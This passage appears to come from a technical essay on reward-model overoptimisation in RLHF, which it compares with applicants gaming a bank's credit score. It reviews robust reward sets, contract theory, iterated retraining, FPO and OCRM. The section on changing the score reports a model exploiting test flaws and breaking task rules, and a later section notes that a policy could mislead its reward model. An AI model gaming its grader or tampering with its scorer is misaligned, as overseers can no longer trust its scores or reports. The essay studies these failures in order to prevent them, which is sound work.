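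A developer with a fixed training procedure can deal with part of this problem by running the procedure and reading what the policy writes. The bank can't do the same, because it can't simulate its applicants as accurately. But the developer's test run covers only that procedure, not what others do with a published reward model.

### When the truth lies outside the set

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, their worst-case guarantees weaken only gradually when the truth lies just outside the uncertainty set, but they leave the question open.

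For costs of the same form, their loss function provides part of an answer. Each applicant's strategic hinge loss changes by at most one point for each point of reach. If the true reach lies $\Delta$ beyond the planned interval, the average loss is therefore at most $\Delta$ higher than the worst average in the set. Suppose a bank's worst average loss is 0.25 and its applicants can move 0.1 points further than it planned for. Its loss, and so its error rate, is then at most 0.35. The error rate can still jump within this limit, as it does when a whole plane of applicants crosses the threshold at once. The argument doesn't cover costs that aren't based on a norm, or applicants who don't respond rationally.

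A similar argument applies to a policy if the developer measures distance by the largest difference on any single answer. If the true reward never differs from some reward in the set by more than $\Delta$, the policy's guaranteed value falls by at most $\Delta$. But data can only limit the average difference. A true reward could match one in the set on every answer except a rare one, where it is 5 points lower. The average difference would be close to zero, but a policy that always gives the rare answer would earn 5 points less than its guarantee.

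Most published guarantees rely on assumptions that rule out the problem. The theorem in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) requires that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the data cover a high-quality policy well. The max-min guarantee of Liu and colleagues requires the true reward to have the assumed correlation, and their constraints do not cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

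### Changing the score without changing the answer

All these sets assume that the recorded score is the reward model's score for the policy's answer. A policy that can run code may be able to interfere with the scoring process or read information that the process is meant to hide. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in software tests or broke the rules of tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The graders were not learned reward models, so the result shows that policies can behave in ways the sets leave out, but it does not measure how often they would do so against a reward model.

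A larger set of answers or reward functions would not help, because neither set covers cases where the policy affects the scorer itself. The developer has to prevent this by other means, such as running the reward model where the policy's code cannot reach it.

### Unknown actions and a share of the output

Economists have a model in which unknown actions do much less damage. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers an employer who knows only some of the actions a worker can take. The employer sees the output $y$ but not the action, cannot pay less than zero, and wants the highest profit it can guarantee whatever else the worker can do.

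Suppose the employer pays a fixed share $\alpha$ of output. Let $V$ be the most that the worker can expect to earn, after the cost of effort, from the known actions. Extra options can't make the worker worse off, so whatever the worker chooses must bring an expected payment of at least $V$. The employer keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for every unit that it pays, which gives

$$\text{expected profit}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,V.$$

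For example, suppose the known action produces 100 and costs the worker 25. The best share to give the worker is then $\sqrt{25/100} = 1/2$. The worker can earn 25 after costs, so the employer is sure to make at least 25. In the worst case, the worker produces 50 without effort, and they each get 25.

Other contracts can fail badly. A bonus of 50 for any output of at least 50 pays the same for the known action as the half share, but a worker who can produce exactly 50 without effort would collect all of it. Carroll proves that no contract of any shape guarantees more than the best fixed share. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that an employer can do better by choosing at random between several shares of the output, provided that randomising reduces its exposure to the worst case.

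Training on the true reward would protect a developer in much the same way, with the KL penalty in the role of the worker's cost. For any policy $\pi_0$ that the developer already had in mind, the optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r^*]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

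The policy may discover behaviour that nobody had thought of, but it will only adopt that behaviour if the true reward justifies the penalty.

A proxy score breaks the link between what the worker earns and what the employer gets. Suppose the employer pays a share of a score $s=y+d$, where $d$ is the amount by which the score overstates output, and the score is accurate for the known action. The worker still earns at least $V$, but the employer's guarantee becomes

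$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,V-\mathbb{E}[d].$$

If the worker finds an effortless way to score 50 while producing nothing, the employer pays 25 and gets nothing. Similarly, the guarantee for the developer's policy falls by the policy's average overrating minus any overrating of $\pi_0$, and an unknown action can be overrated by any amount.

Carroll extends the theorem to contracts that also use other measurements. The best contract is a weighted sum of all the measurements plus a constant, but output must be one of them. He also warns that the model is unsuitable when a bad action, such as stealing the whole output, could bring the worker a very large private benefit. To base training on true output, the developer would need someone to judge the answers the policy gives after training has changed it.

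## Would repeated correction work better?

A bank that keeps retraining its score doesn't have to predict how applicants will respond, because it can observe what they do and adjust. A developer can do the same by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers. But retraining can settle on a mediocre score, and it doesn't help the people the early versions misjudge.

### What retraining settles on

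Suppose the bank retrains after every deployment and each time picks the model that best fits the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining would not change it.

They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under conditions on the loss and the population. Changing the parameters by one unit may move the data by at most $\varepsilon$ in Wasserstein distance. Moving a data point by one unit may change the slope of the loss by at most $b$. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in the parameters by at least some amount $a$. A one-unit change in the deployed model then changes the next model by at most $\varepsilon b/a$. If this ratio is below 1, the distance to the stable model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ shrinks every round:

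$$\|\theta_k-\theta_{\text{PS}}\|\;\le\;\Big(\frac{\varepsilon b}{a}\Big)^k\,\|\theta_0-\theta_{\text{PS}}\|.$$

With a ratio of ½, ten rounds remove 99.9% of the initial distance. Without any one of the conditions, retraining may never converge.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, as the two bell curves show. Good borrowers score around 2, bad borrowers around −2, and everyone can add up to 1 point. A bank that ignores gaming starts with a threshold of 0. Everyone who started between −1 and 0 moves up to exactly 0, and most of them are bad borrowers. When the bank retrains, it raises the threshold just enough to reject this group. Applicants then move up to the new threshold, and the bank raises it again.

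The process stops at 0.5, where the group at the threshold contains equal numbers of good and bad borrowers. The error rate has fallen from 8.0% to 3.7%, but a threshold of 1 would lower it to 2.3%. In the bank's data, a threshold of 1 looks worse than 0.5 because it would reject people who score between 0.5 and 1, most of whom would repay. But if the bank used that threshold, those people would raise their scores to 1. Every threshold from 0.5 to 1 is stable in this example. The theorem's guarantee of a single stable model does not apply, because a count of errors is not strongly convex.

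The bank can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once, but it generally has to try other models to check whether that one is the best. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe search methods that do this, though every trial exposes real applicants to a rule that may be bad.

A bank can also use fewer deployments if it collects more data. If it redeploys after every applicant, it needs on the order of $1/\delta$ deployments, and as many applicants, to bring the expected squared distance from the stable model down to $\delta$. If it instead collects about $k^\alpha$ applicants before redeploying for the $k$th time, it needs on the order of $\delta^{-1/\alpha}$ deployments and $\delta^{-(1+\alpha)/\alpha}$ applicants. (The survey prints the exponent for deployments as $\alpha$, which does not fit its count of applicants.) With $\alpha=2$ and $\delta=0.0001$, and ignoring constants, the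 second schedule cuts deployments from 10,000 to 100 but raises the number of applicants from 10,000 to a million.

### Few mistakes in total

In online strategic classification, applicants arrive one at a time and may change their features, and the designer updates the classifier after seeing the changed features and the true label. Researchers study how many mistakes the designer makes while learning. Their guarantees on that number assume that a known class contains a perfect one-shot classifier, which would make no mistakes once people respond to it, so the designer only has to find it.

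When the designer announces each classifier, the best deterministic method makes on the order of $k_{\text{out}}\cdot\text{Ldim}$ mistakes in the worst case, however many applicants arrive. $k_{\text{out}}$ is the largest number of feature combinations one applicant can present. Ldim, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes an adversary could force on the best deterministic learner if nobody gamed the classifier. If $k_{\text{out}}$ is 10 and Ldim is 5, the method makes on the order of 50 mistakes in the worst case.

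This bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen, so any applicant may be one of the 50 the bank misjudges. It also assumes the bank updates after every applicant. If the bank can update only once per 1,000 applicants, it could repeat each mistake up to 1,000 times before correcting it, for a total of up to 50,000 mistakes.

Hiding the classifier may seem to help. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study applicants who know only a bank's past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them. A classifier's weight is multiplied by $\gamma$ each round. With $\gamma=0.9$, seven rounds after the bank replaces its old classifiers, they still make up about half of the average.

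In the worst case, hiding the classifier multiplies the mistakes of a deterministic method by $1/(1-\gamma)$ in some settings and by $k_{\text{in}}$ in others, where $k_{\text{in}}$ is the largest number of original feature combinations that can be made to look the same. The first factor is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. The second arises because people who are guessing at the rule may change their features in vain, and the bank cannot tell what those features were originally. If they knew the rule and could not meet it, they would have no reason to change anything, and the bank would see their real features. Shao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can keep total mistakes within roughly the original bound multiplied by both factors.

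### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

For an assistant, the developer can run the rounds before release, so bad early versions need not reach users. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested what such rounds achieve. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from those choices. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained on that proxy. Most versions of the experiment used eight random seeds.

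The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference policy. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the reference policy kept a positive gold reward at that distance. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

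Keeping all the old comparisons worked best. This gave the fourth reward model about 4,000 comparisons, while the first had 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from quantity alone. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first. They had no more data than it did, so their improvement must have come from what the comparisons covered.

Restarting the policy also mattered, because a better reward model was not enough to repair a policy that had overoptimised an earlier one. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway back towards the earlier starting point helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

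These results probably overstate the benefit of iteration, because the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the outcome. A consistent error by human annotators, such as a preference for padded responses, would persist through every round.

Wolf and colleagues also point out that the convergence theorem gives no guarantee here, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the trained policy. By the formula for the optimal policy, raising one answer's score by 0.001 points at their KL coefficient of 0.0001 multiplies its odds by about 22,000. A larger coefficient makes the policy less sensitive, but the theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural reward models lack.

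### Loops that never settle

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that repeated training on a policy's own answers can cycle or collapse. They study methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. For one of these methods, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]\Big),$$

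where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the answers for comparison. In the loop, the latest policy supplies some or all of them and may also replace the reference policy.

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, and the developer makes each new policy the next reference policy. The formula then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by $e^{0.1/\beta}$ every round. With $\beta=0.2$, those odds grow by a factor of about 22,000 after 20 rounds, even though people prefer that answer only 60% of the time.

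Preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 90% of the time. If the reference policy stays fixed at an even mixture of the three and the latest policy supplies all the answers, small departures from that mixture grow whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.23, and the policy keeps shifting towards whichever answer beats the one it currently favours. If the developer instead replaces the reference policy each round, small departures grow at any $\beta$. Chen and colleagues identify settings that guarantee convergence, so a developer can avoid these failures by updating less aggressively and relying less on the policy's own answers.

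### Steering the next reward model

With a separate reward model, the policy's answers also determine which mistakes the developer will correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe this as a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader. The policy has parameters $\theta$, and the reward model follows with the parameters $\phi$ that best fit the policy's answers:

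$$\max_\theta\;J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big),\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi).$$

$J$ is the usual objective of score minus KL penalty, and $L$ is the reward model's loss on the policy's answers. Ordinary training treats $\phi$ as fixed. A full derivative also counts how a change in the answers alters the next reward model, which amounts to training on the effective reward

$$r_{\text{eff}}(x,y)=r(x,y)+\bar g^\top I(x,y),\qquad I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y).$$

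The influence $I$ is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would shift if this answer counted slightly more in training. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, and $\ell$ is the loss on this answer. The vector $\bar g$ is the gradient of the average score of the policy's answers with respect to those parameters. The added term therefore measures how much an answer would raise future scores by changing the reward model.

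Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving this term out causes alignment collapse. The policy moves to answers that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining corrects those scores, the policy has moved to other overrated answers. They prove that in a simplified version with a linear reward model, the policy's actions never leave the line set by the reward model's initial weights. Retraining uses data only from that line, so the reward model cannot learn that better actions lie elsewhere.

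Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the score. With squared error and $r^*$ for the true reward, the approximation is

$$-\big(r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\|^2,$$

so overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain them. Suppose the reward model gives a padded answer 3 points although it is worth 1, and gives a short answer 2 points, which is right. If the squared gradient is 1 and the correction has a weight of 0.6, the padded answer drops to 1.8 and the short one stays at 2.

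The approximation looks safer than the exact term. Under the exact term, an overrated answer can earn a bonus if correcting its score would raise the scores of other answers. A policy that plans ahead still optimizes for high scores rather than good answers, and it could use its influence to mislead the reward model. The approximation removes this incentive because it counts only how training on an answer changes that answer's own score.

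In a simulation with ten-dimensional actions and a small neural reward model, standard training drifted away from the best action, while FPO reached it. But this version of FPO used the true reward of every action, which a developer does not have. Two simpler changes also largely fixed standard training. One was enlarging the reward model from 32 to 256 units per hidden layer. The other was keeping all past data instead of only the latest 50 samples, which agrees with what Wolf and colleagues found.

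A test with language models used a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and 500 prompts. For each prompt, training picked one of eight candidate answers and made it more likely. A second version of FPO needed no extra labels because it estimated the reward model's error from how the model's scores had changed in the latest update. Another language model judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness.

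| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| FPO with estimated errors vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| FPO with true preferences vs estimated errors | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The version a developer could use in practice won 54.6% of non-tied comparisons in a single training run. The larger advantage came from consulting the source of true preferences about every candidate, which takes many more labels than standard training. That source was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, which rated answers by how likely it was to produce them. The correction may therefore have worked partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy near its starting point. The reported comparisons also leave out the starting model, so they do not show whether standard training had made the policy worse.

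### Reusing the old labels

Without collecting new comparisons, a developer can reweight the old ones as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) take this approach in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* because a reward model usually cannot match human preferences everywhere. Ordinary training finds the reward model that best fits the reference policy's answers. A different reward model may best fit a later policy's answers, and more data from the reference policy would not reveal it.

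Their method, OCRM, multiplies the loss on each comparison by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. If the policy now gives both answers five times as often as the reference policy did, the comparison counts 25 times. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons drawn from the current policy. Retraining after every update would take too much computation, so OCRM alternates between retraining the reward model and running many policy updates.

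Ackermann and colleagues report that their method produces better final policies than standard PPO and several related methods, in both summarisation and general instruction following. They do not claim that it leads to the optimal policy.

OCRM depends on overlap between the two policies. Language models give every text some probability, so the weights always exist, but a finite dataset may contain no examples of what the policy now does. In the paper's error bound, the excess loss grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the bound the same takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

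The chi-squared divergence gives a rough idea of how quickly the old data become less useful. If the divergence is 99 for every prompt, the average squared weight of a pair is $100^2$. By a common rule of thumb, 100,000 old comparisons then carry about as much information as 10 fresh ones. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them less extreme, but the reward model fits the current policy less closely. OCRM therefore suits moderate drift. It also needs the current policy's probabilities, so someone who publishes a reward model cannot apply OCRM on behalf of the people who use it.

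### When to commit once

None of these experiments compares a robust one-shot reward model with an iterated one at equal labelling cost. Wolf and colleagues did not test a cautious ensemble trained with all 4,000 labels used on the reference policy's answers. The choice therefore depends on how much harm a bad round does and how soon useful feedback arrives.

Suppose the bank knows only that the reach in the bell-curve example lies between 1 and 3. The table gives the highest possible extra error, in percentage points, if the reach stays the same and the bank can work it out from the number of people at the threshold.

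| Plan | First round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Robust threshold of 2, never changed | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Assume a reach of 1, then correct | 22.7 | 0 |
| Robust threshold of 2, then correct | 5.7 | 0 |

By the fourth round, even the careless guess has done less total damage than the fixed robust threshold. The bank does best if it starts with the robust threshold and then corrects it, so robust training helps even when correction is possible. With 10,000 applicants per round, correction prevents up to about 570 wrong decisions in every later round. Committing to one threshold makes sense if redeployment would cost more than those wrong decisions, or if few applicants remain by the time the bank can act. The bank can immediately see how many people are at the threshold, but it may wait years to learn who defaults, so if it suspects that its labels are wrong, correction could come too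 late for most of the people it scores.

Training the reward model only once is harder to justify when the developer also trains the policy and can pay for new labels, especially if optimisation is strong enough to take the policy far from the labelled answers. The developer can run a few rounds of correction before release, keeping all the comparisons and restarting the policy each time. More rounds will not help if the annotators cannot recognise the flaw, and in that case the developer should optimise less or find better judges. Publishing a reward model for others to optimise without limit is even riskier.
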